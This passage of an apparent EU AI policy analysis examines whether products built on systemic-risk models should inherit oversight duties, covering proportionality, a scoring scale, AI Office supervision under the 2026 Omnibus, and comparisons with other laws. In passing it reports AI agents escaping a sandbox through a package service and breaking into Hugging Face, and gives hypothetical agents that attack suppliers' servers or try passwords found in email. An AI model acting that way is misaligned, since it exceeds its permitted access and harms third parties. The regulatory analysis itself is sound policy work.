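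Duties on modifiers might also discourage open release. If companies avoid open-weight models because of the paperwork, developers have less reason to publish them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Williams and colleagues say one benefit of modification is that outside developers find safety problems and develop fixes. They also mention that Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. A duty on everyone who fine-tunes a model would therefore cover a huge number of people.

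Restricting the duty to systemic-risk models would make that number much smaller. How much the duty discouraged release would depend on what it required. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the obligations of general-purpose model providers as manageable and gives documentation as its example. Comparing refusals before and after fine-tuning is closer to documentation than to a full systemic-risk evaluation, and few companies would give up a useful model to avoid it.

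Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, then add targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modification causing concrete harm, perhaps because the connection is hard to prove. The small number of cases is a reason to be cautious about heavy duties, but a company that fine-tunes the downloaded weights of a systemic-risk model seems to be the kind of modifier the targeted duties are meant for.

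The model's status is a more sensible trigger for closer oversight here than it was for the agent that updates laptops, because losing safeguards matters more when the model has frontier abilities. A rule would also need to depend on who controls the safeguards. It would cover the second and third companies but not the first, because the model's developer can still filter the first company's requests and cut off its access. The second company has not changed the model, so it could reasonably rely on the developer's tests of the weights and check only the filters and permissions it has added.

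## A booking assistant on the same model: the proportionality objection

A restaurant-booking assistant uses the same systemic-risk model as the coding agent, through the developer's API. After a diner confirms the details, the assistant's only tool sends the date, time, number of guests and name to a booking service. It can't browse the web, read email or run programs. If a system takes on systemic risk simply by containing such a model, this assistant needs the same closer oversight as an agent that changes the software on ten million laptops.

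Most people would find that excessive, and the EU law principle of proportionality provides a fairly exact reason. A measure that restricts a freedom must be suitable for its aim and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well. Its burden must also not outweigh its benefit. The freedom here is the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

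According to Gasiola and colleagues, the legislators who wrote the AI Act had already compared a system's possible harm with its purpose, and then the benefit of regulating it with the impact on companies and authorities. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but permits it for medical or safety reasons, even though the technology may be identical. For products with minimal risk, the legislators accepted the remaining risk because they thought the burdens of regulation would outweigh its benefits. Automatic inheritance would reverse that decision for every product built on a frontier model, whatever its purpose.

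### What the rule would achieve

A measure can be suitable even if it only contributes to its aim. Automatic inheritance would bring the coding agent under closer oversight, so the rule as a whole probably passes this step. It would achieve almost nothing for the booking assistant, though this is less obvious than it seems, because a model's dangerous abilities can get out of a product in two ways.

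One way is through the tool. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a service that was only supposed to fetch software packages, so a single connection isn't automatically safe. But the booking company can have ordinary software check each field before sending it, requiring a valid date and between one and twenty guests. Only the name allows free text, and the company can limit its length and characters, so even a model that is very good at finding software flaws would have few ways to exploit the connection.

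The other is through conversation. Someone could ask the assistant to write a virus, and if it answers freely, it passes on the model's skill without using any tool. But the developer's filters still apply, and the same person could ask the developer's own chatbot. The company can also restrict the assistant to answering a few questions about the reservation. With the filters and this restriction in place, the assistant adds hardly any danger beyond what the model already poses.

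Closer oversight would do little to reduce the remaining danger, such as the risk of a cyberattack. If the company registered the assistant, an authority would learn that another product uses the model. If the company had to meet the full high-risk duties, it would also set up a quality-management system and keep logs of users' restaurant bookings.

### Milder measures

The EU already oversees the model itself. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to enforce the rules for models. Some requests concerned safety, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model. Such an evaluation would benefit every product that uses the model,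 including the booking assistant, and would require nothing of the assistant's maker.

Developers can also limit who gets a model. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic planned to restrict Claude Mythos to vetted partners, partly to give security teams time to prepare for new threats. A single restriction like this keeps a dangerous ability out of thousands of ordinary products.

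Builders also have some responsibilities and options. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, another CERRE paper, that EU market-surveillance law requires providers to report any of their AI systems that they have reason to believe presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if it isn't high-risk. The Commission has also opened a channel for builders to report suspected violations by the developers of their models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Neither measure requires builders to look for problems, which is acceptable for an assistant that reserves tables but not for one that installs code.

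For the booking assistant, the milder measures seem to work as well as closer oversight would. They work less well for the coding agent, because none of them requires anyone to check how it delivers its updates. But a rule based on what an agent has permission to do would cover the coding agent without relying on automatic inheritance or burdening the booking assistant. It would also cover an update agent built on a smaller model.

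Automatic inheritance is weakest at this step. Its supporters can answer that a company can easily find out whether its product uses a systemic-risk model, while a test based on permissions leaves room for argument and misleading descriptions. If many companies described their products dishonestly, the milder rule might not be equally effective. Gasiola and colleagues also stress that legislators have discretion in such balancing, so a court might uphold a rule that is blunter than it needs to be.

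### How many products the rule would cover

The number of products depends first on the number of models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, identified 33 publicly disclosed models whose training probably took at least 10^25 FLOP. It believed another 22 were below this threshold but could not rule out that they had reached it. Its list ends in mid-2025, so the current number is higher.

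Even the figure of 33 is partly guesswork, because many developers don't publish their training compute. For some models, Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5×10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9×10^24, which is below it.

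The number will also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 in its more cautious scenario and 528 in its more aggressive one. Each of these models would have used at least ten times the compute at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, an inheritance rule would gradually extend to products built on models that have fallen far behind the frontier.

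Products are harder to count than models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of agents. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that act with some independence, handle general tasks and are available to the public. Each also had to be prominent in some way, for instance because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The researchers collected 45 pieces of information on each agent from public sources and asked the companies for corrections, but only four sent substantive comments.

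Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which suggests that an inheritance rule would cover most of the best-known agents, although these families also include small models that may not count as systemic-risk models. The survey is much less informative about ordinary products because it leaves out agents made for a single field, so neither the booking assistant nor the laptop-update agent would have qualified.

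A public directory that Staufer and colleagues mention lists more than 600 agentic products. As a rough estimate, the rule could cover several hundred products from that directory alone if most of them rely on the same model families. The directory doesn't include ordinary chatbots and writing tools, or the software that companies build for their own staff. Staufer and colleagues also cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

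Meyers and colleagues also quote Meta's claim that tens of thousands of start-ups were using or evaluating its Llama 2 model. Meta had an incentive to count generously, and start-ups that were only evaluating the model were not necessarily selling products built on it. Llama 2 is also an older model that does not appear on Epoch AI's list. Still, it seems reasonable to guess that automatic inheritance would cover thousands of products in the EU, and possibly tens of thousands. Many of them would probably resemble the booking assistant more than the coding agent.

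### What the benefit could justify

The full high-risk duties would be less work for the booking company than for a company that sells hiring software, but they would still be a lot of work for a small company without a compliance department.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much work the benefit could justify. Suppose a faulty update makes the owners of ten million laptops each lose an hour of work. If an hour of work is worth €30, the damage is €300 million. A test before launch that lowers the yearly probability of such a failure by 0.1 percentage points would then save an expected €300,000 a year. The coding agent's builder could run a serious testing programme for that amount.

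If the booking assistant's worst plausible failure ruins 20,000 reservations at €50 each, the damage is €1 million. The same reduction in probability is then worth €1,000 a year, or a few days of one employee's time. If ten thousand similar products each spent €20,000 a year on compliance, they would spend €200 million to prevent €10 million of expected damage. Even this comparison overstates the rule's benefit, because ruined reservations are an ordinary failure that an older model could cause just as easily, not the systemic risk the rule is supposed to reduce.

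Expected damage can be a poor guide to rare disasters, since tiny probabilities are easy to underestimate. Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would give more weight to how bad a harm could be. That approach gives good reason to test the coding agent even if a disastrous update seems very unlikely, but it changes little for the booking assistant, because the worst its tool can do is reserve a lot of tables.

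### The incentive to stay below the line

A builder could avoid automatic inheritance by choosing a model below the systemic-risk threshold. This would be harmless for the booking company, and perhaps sensible, since reserving a table doesn't require a frontier model and a smaller one would probably cost less.

The coding agent's builder would have the same incentive, with worse results. It would reduce its paperwork by giving control of ten million laptops to a model whose developer has no Article 55 duties.

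Distillation, in which a large model trains a smaller one to produce similar results with far less computing power, makes oversight easier to avoid. Meyers and colleagues think the smaller model is likely to inherit the original's risks, even if its own training stays below the threshold. The Commission treats the smaller model as part of the original only if the original developer made it or had it made. A builder who wants to avoid oversight would therefore do best to use a model distilled by another company, which may know very little about the original's dangers.

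Meyers and colleagues also object more generally to compute thresholds. When the law uses a simple number as a stand-in for risk, companies and authorities spend their time on the number, and some companies will try to game it. The threshold will include some harmless models and exclude some dangerous ones. They write that for agents, it "would not meaningfully capture" whether there is a systemic risk at all. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project, and both would benefit from looser rules. Even so, the point about agents is hard to dispute when the booking assistant and the coding agent use the same model.

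The threshold has advantages. Its supporters argue that compute is objective, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it. Meyers and colleagues accept that it helped the Commission get started without long debates about what counts as a high-impact capability. They expect it to matter less over time, because the AI Office will gain experience and only a manageable number of developers will have models that might pose systemic risk. This expectation doesn't apply to products, because no authority could study thousands of builders individually. An inheritance rule would probably have to rely on the crude threshold for much longer.

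The Commission may eventually find a better measure of models. Its in-house research centre has presented six reports by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models, including one on compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). But even a perfect measure would give the booking assistant and the coding agent the same result, because both run on the same model.

### When many harmless products fail together

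Supporters of the inheritance argument can reply that the booking assistant shouldn't be judged by itself. Hacker and colleagues describe how one model can become a single point of failure for hundreds of applications. If the model is biased, for instance, the same bias can appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Staufer and colleagues warn that agents built on the same few models share those models' outages, price changes and safety regressions (updates that make a model less safe).

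If an update made the model read 5/6 as 6 May instead of 5 June, the booking assistant would reserve tables for the wrong day, which would be annoying. On the same morning, accounting agents using the same model would pay invoices on the wrong date, and scheduling tools would move hospital appointments.

Separate assessments would not reveal this danger. Suppose a thousand products each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten products will fail, and the chance that even a hundred will fail is practically zero. If every failure comes from a fault in the shared model, there is a 1% chance that all thousand products fail together and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, and each company would correctly report a risk of 1%. To tell the two cases apart, an assessor would have to examine the model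 and know how many products depend on it.

This supports overseeing the shared model much more than overseeing each product. The developer can test an update before releasing it, introduce it gradually and keep the old version available. An authority could ask the developer how many customers use the model and for what, since a developer that sells access through an API already has customer records. The authority would learn less about how downloaded models are used, so registering the more important products would help there. The booking company does not need to carry out a conformity assessment in either case.

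Companies can also protect their products by switching to another model. Nine of the 30 agents in the index explicitly let users choose among models from different providers. But Hacker and colleagues warn that different models may fail in similar ways if their developers used similar data or designs. Researchers can measure how correlated the errors are by giving two models the same tasks. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of the tasks. If both are wrong on 5%, the second model fails on half the tasks the first gets wrong, so it is a much weaker backup than its 10% error rate suggests.

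A high correlation would make backups less reliable, but it still wouldn't justify inspecting the booking assistant. It would justify comparing the main models with one another, which a central authority could do far better than a company that reserves tables. It would also justify requiring a way of working without AI for any product whose failure could injure someone, such as a hospital scheduling tool.

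A shared fault might not count as systemic risk under the AI Act, since an older model can also misread a date. It could count under the broader account that Hacker and colleagues propose, whose criteria are the scale of the damage, whether the harm to society exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it might be irreversible, and whether failures can cascade. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often such faults occur.

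### A graduated rule

A better rule might use the model's status as one factor among several. It could also assess the finished product on factors that the AI Act already mentions for models, such as reach, autonomy, access to tools and removable safeguards.

The scale below is only an illustration, and no authority uses it. A product gets one point if it contains a systemic-risk model, and up to two points for each of the other factors:

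- **Autonomy:** none if the user approves each important action, two if the user mostly watches.
- **Permissions:** none for one fixed action, one for access to the user's own files and accounts, two if the product can run code.
- **Reach:** none for a few hundred customers, two for millions of people or devices.
- **Missing safeguards:** none if the product has both the developer's filters and effective limits set by the builder, one if it has only one of these, two if it has neither.

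Up to three points would bring no new duties. Four to six would require registration and incident reporting, and seven or more would also require a test of the whole product, with its real tools and permissions, before launch.

| | Booking assistant | Office assistant | Coding agent | Coding agent on an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model status | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
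| Permissions | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reach | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Missing safeguards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The booking assistant, which has a few hundred thousand users, would have no new duties. The coding agent would need a test before launch, even if its builder switched to a smaller model. The office assistant's maker would have to report the break-in at the supplier's server, but would not have to test for it in advance.

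The model's status doesn't change the duties of any product in the table, partly because the scale gives it only one point. If it were worth two, the office assistant would score seven and need a test before launch, while the same assistant on an ordinary model would score five and need only registration and incident reporting. The weight therefore matters most for products in the middle of the scale. The right weight depends on how much more often a frontier model misbehaves than an ordinary one in the same product with the same permissions, and the recent intrusions don't show that.

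Adding up points can also give silly results. Suppose the booking assistant served millions of people and reserved tables without asking them first, and its builder relied entirely on the model developer's filters. It would score six, the same as the office assistant, even though it could still only reserve tables. A rule could avoid this by starting with two questions. Can the product do more than a few fixed, harmless actions? Does it let users talk freely to the model without the developer's filters? If both answers are no, the builder can skip the scoring.

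Safeguards are the hardest factor to score. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, they reduced dangerous behaviour more than a hundredfold, so two points may be far too few. But outsiders can rarely check whether a product's safeguards work. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of their 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than its model. A company with a blank entry may still have done testing, but a regulator would have to ask, and a company scoring itself would have plenty of room for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe. A builder should therefore get credit only for safeguards it can demonstrate.

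Permissions may also change after the sale. In many of the business products in the index, customers decide which tools an agent can use and whether it needs approval before acting. Meyers and colleagues think the deployer is often best placed to set such limits, and that many risks will appear only once an agent is in use. They trust monitoring and incident reports more than assessments before launch. This approach fits the middle level of the scale well. The coding agent probably still needs a test before launch, because an incident report could come only after ten million laptops had stopped working.

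The booking company would spend perhaps ten minutes answering the two opening questions. It would have to answer them again if it later let the assistant read diners' email and pay deposits from their bank accounts.

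## Oversight by reach or by provider: the 2023 proposal and the 2026 transfer to the AI Office

The graduated scale gives points for reach, an idea that EU lawmakers have already tried once. In October 2023, during negotiations on the AI Act, Spain proposed extra duties for AI systems with very many users. At the time, Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 instead moved some systems to a central supervisor, mainly according to who made them. Neither approach depends on whether the model inside a product has systemic risk.

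### Systems used "at scale"

*Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (European AI Forum, 2023) describes three tiers in Spain's outline. The first set transparency requirements for all foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models. The second added requirements for "very capable" models, identified by computing power. The third covered widely used general-purpose AI systems, with thresholds for the number of registered business or retail users.

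The third tier would have put duties on the product as well as the model, as supporters of the inheritance argument want. It was less clear what those duties would be. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency, offered "potential landing zones" for a compromise but no draft articles.

Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) asked lawmakers to reject the third tier. Google argued that the number of users is a poor measure of danger, because a system with few users can do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another system for trivial tasks. Criminals will look for a tool that helps them, whether or not it is popular. The number of users also changes over time, and nobody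 knows it before launch. Google wanted duties for general-purpose AI only where companies use it in high-risk applications.

Google had an obvious interest, since its own products would probably have exceeded any threshold, but its argument is convincing for deliberate misuse. It is weaker for ordinary failures. A faulty agent update that breaks one laptop in a thousand will break ten if the agent runs on 10,000 laptops, and 10,000 if it runs on ten million. Google accepted that harm from known risks can become more likely as more people use a system. It preferred performance tests, which it compared to car crash tests. But a crash test uses the finished car, so the comparison supports testing products more than testing models.

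The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies, said in a joint statement with the developer Aleph Alpha and two other firms that the tiers did not fit the Act's focus on specific uses. It suggested dividing models by openness instead. Developers that published their model and its risk documentation would have had no further duties, while the others would have needed outside testing. The European consumer organisation BEUC instead feared "a weak and unclear approach", according to Agence Europe's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*.

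The third tier would probably not have covered the coding agent, which may reach ten million laptops but does one job, so it might not have counted as a general-purpose system. The office assistant does many jobs but has only a few hundred customers. The tier would mainly have covered popular chatbots and the office assistants of large companies.

The way of counting users would have mattered too. With a threshold of 10,000 registered business users, the figure the Council later used for models, a general assistant running on ten million computers in 2,000 large firms would have fallen below the threshold, while one used by 10,000 self-employed accountants would have met it.

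### From the product's users to the model's users

Negotiators met on 24 October without agreeing on foundation models or general-purpose systems, the Council of the EU recorded. The argument then turned to whether the models themselves should have binding rules. In its draft of 5 November, the presidency set out duties for foundation models and asked providers of the most powerful ones to register them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). France, Germany and Italy opposed stricter rules for a top tier of models and wanted to regulate AI primarily by its use, TIME reported. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, described their position as "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements.

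On 28 November the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a new compromise that dropped the separate tier for systems used at scale and counted the users of models instead. It presumed that a model had a significant impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. A model could be classed as having systemic risk for either its capabilities or its reach, so a popular model of modest ability would have been covered unless its provider could show that it posed no such risk.

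The presidency said its new rules for general-purpose systems were meant to fit the risk-based approach, which is roughly what Google and the European AI Forum had asked for, but that doesn't prove either of them changed anyone's mind. The dispute over models was much larger, and dropping the third tier may simply have left one less thing to argue about.

The final Act kept the user count in a weaker form. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model that doesn't meet the ordinary test for systemic risk, including the number of registered end-users and the same presumption about 10,000 business users. But reaching that number is no longer enough to classify a model as systemic-risk, because the Commission still has to decide that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Lawmakers also lowered the compute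 threshold from 10^26 FLOP in the November text to 10^25.

Registered users are easiest to count when a model is available through an API. A developer that publishes a model's weights may have no registered users, even if thousands of companies run the model. If the Commission designates a model because many companies use it, the developer takes on new duties, but the duties of the companies that built on the model stay the same, however popular their products are.

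The November text also contained a rule relevant to the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026. If customers could use a general-purpose system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to list the high-risk uses in the instructions and meet adapted requirements. That rule is close to the Commission's present view that an assistant sold for almost anything is high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. The lawmakers did not keep it. The much narrower Recital 161, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's edition, provides that national authorities should cooperate with the AI Office when they check whether such systems comply. The lawmakers' decision not to adopt a rule based on what a system can do counts somewhat against the Commission's reading, although the Commission can say that abandoned drafts prove little about the meaning of the final text.

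### Article 75 before and after the Omnibus

The plan for a central supervisor dates from the same weeks. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the presidency wanted to give the Commission exclusive power to enforce certain duties for foundation models. National authorities were to keep responsibility for AI systems, and the Council called the existing arrangements for those systems "well-functioning".

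The final Act left supervision of AI systems to national authorities unless the same provider made both the model and the system. In that case, the AI Office would supervise the system, with the powers of a market surveillance authority.

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote this rule. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office is "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

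- Systems based on general-purpose models, if one company, or several companies in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system.
- Systems that "constitute or that are integrated into" a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers. A developer can't avoid the AI Office by selling its chatbot through a subsidiary, because both companies belong to the same undertaking.

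The AI Office does not supervise four kinds of system in the first group: those related to the regulated products in Annex I, those for critical infrastructure, those for the administration of justice, and certain systems that financial institutions, law enforcement and border authorities provide. National authorities are responsible for these, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. For example, if a developer adapted its own update agent to help run a power grid's safety controls, a national authority would supervise it.

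For the second group, it doesn't matter who made the model. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justify central supervision by citing the platforms' "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms". Under the Digital Services Act, a platform counts as very large at 45 million monthly users in the EU. This brings back a user threshold, but one based on the platform's users rather than the AI system's. The AI Office therefore supervises a restaurant-booking assistant built into such a platform even if hardly anyone uses it, but supervises the coding agent on ten million laptops only if the model's developer also made the agent.

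Systemic-risk status is not a criterion for either group. The Commission's original proposal would have centralised oversight of "a large number" of systems, according to a summary by the Council of the EU. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in January, in *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines*, that the governments' first compromise text limited the central powers. Someone may have suggested systemic-risk status as the dividing line during these talks, but the final article and its explanatory recitals do not mention it. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot whose maker trained a small general-purpose model for it, but not a start-up's agent built on the most capable model in the world.

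### The same agent from two sellers

Suppose a developer sells an office agent built on its own systemic-risk model. A start-up buys API access to that model and sells an agent with the same tools, permissions and instructions. Neither agent is high-risk.

| | Developer's agent | Start-up's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for the agent | Banned practices, staff knowledge of AI, transparency | The same |
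| Who supervises the seller | AI Office | National authority |
| Who supervises the customers | National authorities | National authorities |
| Who has the Article 55 duties for the model | Developer | Developer |
| Who supervises the model | AI Office | AI Office |

The Omnibus changed who supervises the developer's agent but not the duties that apply to it. The AI Office can check whether the agent tells people they are talking to a machine. It can't penalise the developer for skipping a pre-launch test of the finished agent, because the product rules don't require one for agents that aren't high-risk. If the agent were high-risk, both sellers would eventually have the full duties, but the developer would report serious incidents to the AI Office and the start-up would report them to a national authority.

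The AI Office has considerable powers to enforce existing duties. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its AI systems and an explanation of how they work, and order it to keep data. It can accept a company's promises and make them binding. It can also impose fines and, if the company still doesn't comply, daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office is also responsible for the outside assessment that a few high-risk systems need before sale, though it must hand the work to independent assessment bodies.

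Having the same supervisor for the model and the agent can still help. The AI Office may use what it learns from an inspection for any purpose under the AI Act. If it found that the developer's agent attacks suppliers' servers when it can't find an invoice, it could examine whether the developer had assessed the model properly under Article 55. A change to the model would also protect the start-up's customers. But it would not correct a mistake only the start-up had made, such as giving its agent the passwords to every mailbox.

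Ownership is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI system is. If the developer bought the start-up, supervision of the start-up's agent would move to the AI Office without any change to the agent's code. If a large software company licensed the same model and sold an agent to fifty million office workers, supervision would normally stay with national authorities. Ownership is a better guide to who has the information, because a company that makes both the model and the agent can answer questions about both.

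Exclusive competence also has a disadvantage. A national authority that suspects the developer's agent of breaking the rules can't take enforcement action against the developer. It has to send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must say without undue delay, and within four months, whether it will act. A reply should rarely take the full four months, but OpenAI's agents needed only days to get into Hugging Face.

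### Getting information about the model

If the start-up's agent breaks into a supplier's server, the national authority can ask the start-up for its logs and instructions and look at the permissions it gave the agent. The authority may also want to know whether the developer had seen the model do this before, but the start-up probably can't answer that.

Article 75(3), which the Omnibus left unchanged, gives national authorities a way to find out. If an authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the Office must provide what it considers relevant within 30 days. But this applies only to investigations of high-risk systems, and the start-up's agent isn't high-risk.

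The authority could instead ask the Commission under Article 88(2) to exercise its powers over the model's provider, if this is necessary and proportionate. This route has no deadline. An authority investigating a biased recruitment tool therefore has a firmer right to information about the model than one investigating an agent that attacks other companies' servers.

Lawmakers could fix this by extending the 30-day rule to every system built on a systemic-risk model. That would be a modest and sensible use of the model's status. It would require no extra work from the booking assistant's maker, since the rule would matter only once an authority had a reason to investigate.

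The AI Office is still collecting this kind of information itself. The Commission has not named the companies that received its safety questions of 29 August, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mondaq reports that the AI Office also sent a second set of requests on 29 August, to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with it.

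A model provider that ignores such a request, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine. For systems, the AI Office can start with a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, although the company can be fined for a false answer. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete answer and impose daily penalties until it gets a complete one.

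The developer also sends incident reports under Article 55 to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, without waiting for a request. If the developer noticed the break-in from its API traffic, the start-up's national authority might first learn of it from the developer's report.

### Complaints about the developer

Article 89(2) lets companies that build on someone else's model file a complaint. According to Mondaq, a complaint may concern technical documentation, missing information, copyright or the duty to reduce systemic risk. It can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry, but it does not determine whether the provider is liable.

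This could be useful because builders see things that developers don't. Suppose the maker of the office assistant installs a new version of the model and finds that it now tries any password it comes across in an email, which the developer's documentation doesn't mention. The company can protect its own customers by changing the assistant's permissions, but a complaint could lead to a correction that also protects customers of other companies that use the model.

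A builder may hesitate to complain, however. A twenty-person company whose only product depends on one model has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the developer. The AI Office also has no deadline for dealing with a builder's complaint. The right to complain covers only breaches of the Act, so a builder with an unreliable model would have to show that the developer had neglected a specific duty.

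In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) describes two other channels: a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and a public complaints tool for matters under the AI Office's exclusive competence. An accountant can therefore take a complaint about the developer's agent to the AI Office, but has to take one about the start-up's identical agent to a national authority, which may not be ready to receive it.

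### Who has the staff?

Market surveillance authorities in many countries may not be ready. Each member state had to set up a single contact point for market surveillance and notify the Commission of it by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites. This is an imperfect measure of readiness, since a country could have capable inspectors but not have notified the Commission, or have notified it without hiring any inspectors. Still, the delay was one reason the high-risk duties were postponed.

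The AI Office's capacity is also uncertain. The Omnibus entitles it to "adequate resources", and the recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither specifies how many posts, and funding depends on the EU's budget procedure. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, borrow staff from national authorities if they agree, and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, has criticised the EU for learning about the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. He wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

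A strong reason for central supervision is that few people can test a frontier model for cyber abilities, and 27 national authorities would have to compete with one another and with AI companies to hire them. A central supervisor can also connect similar failures in different countries. If the coding agent's update broke laptops in Portugal and Finland on the same morning, two national authorities might each begin by looking for a local cause.

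National authorities have their own advantages. A financial supervisor knows how a bank decides on loans and can tell when an AI system does it badly, which helps explain the exceptions in Article 75. National staff can also take complaints in the local language and visit the people affected. After the office assistant's break-in, most of the evidence would be in the start-up's logs and on the supplier's server. An inspector from the same country could probably examine both sooner than someone from Brussels.

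If systemic-risk status decided what the AI Office supervises, the office would take on possibly thousands of products from independent companies, most of which it would have no reason to examine. A better division would leave most products with national authorities, give those authorities faster access to information about the models, and send the AI Office only the few products that combine great reach with broad permissions. The coding agent would be one of them, but transferring it would achieve little without new duties, because the AI Office would have the same short list of rules to enforce.

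## How other laws treat a product with a critical component

Other laws besides the AI Act also deal with products built around another company's component. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices, many of which contain a browser, firewall or operating system from another company. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and insurers that rely on outside technology suppliers. China has a separate procedure for applications that call an approved AI model. California and New York regulate the developers of frontier models, and California nearly adopted a broader law, SB 1047, in 2024. None of these laws automatically applies its strictest duties to a product because of a component inside it.

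| Law | What triggers duties downstream | What the downstream company must do | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Selling the product, with stricter checks for certain main functions | Assess the whole product, check its components, fix and report flaws | Reporting began in September 2026; most duties start in December 2027 |
| DORA | Being a financial company, with stricter duties for critical functions | Keep a register of suppliers; agree stricter contracts and plan an exit where the function is critical | First critical suppliers designated in November 2025 |
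| China's filing rules | Offering a generative AI application to the public | Register locally if the application calls an approved model | 105 registrations by the end of 2024; effect on safety unknown |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing | No evidence about downstream products |
| SB 1047 | Fine-tuning a covered model above a threshold | Take on the developer's duties | Vetoed |

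### A browser inside a news app

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sorts products by how much harm could follow if someone exploited their flaws. Most products fall into a default category, which their makers may assess themselves. Others are "important", in class I or class II, or "critical". Firewalls belong to class II, so a company that sells a firewall needs an assessment by an outside body. Under Article 7(1), integrating an important product "shall not in itself render" the larger product subject to the stricter procedures, so a company whose product contains a firewall does not need an outside assessment for that reason alone.

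The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives the example of a news app with an embedded browser. Browsers are on the list of important products, but including one does not move the news app out of the default category. A smartphone similarly contains an operating system and often a password manager, both on the same list, but people buy it for other reasons.

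The EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) classifies a product by its core functionality, meaning the main features without which it could not serve its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *CRA draft guidance*, published in March 2026, a class I product therefore remains in class I even if it contains a critical component, the most sensitive kind. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the final guidance of 27 July keeps the core functionality test.

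Makers have an obvious reason to understate what their products do, since this could spare them the stricter procedures. The Commission's draft tells them not to exaggerate or play down a function for that purpose, and gives contradictions between advertising, instructions and technical documentation as an example of misrepresentation. It also allows each product only one core functionality. That works for a router with a built-in firewall, but less well for an assistant sold for every kind of office work.

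### What the app's maker still has to do

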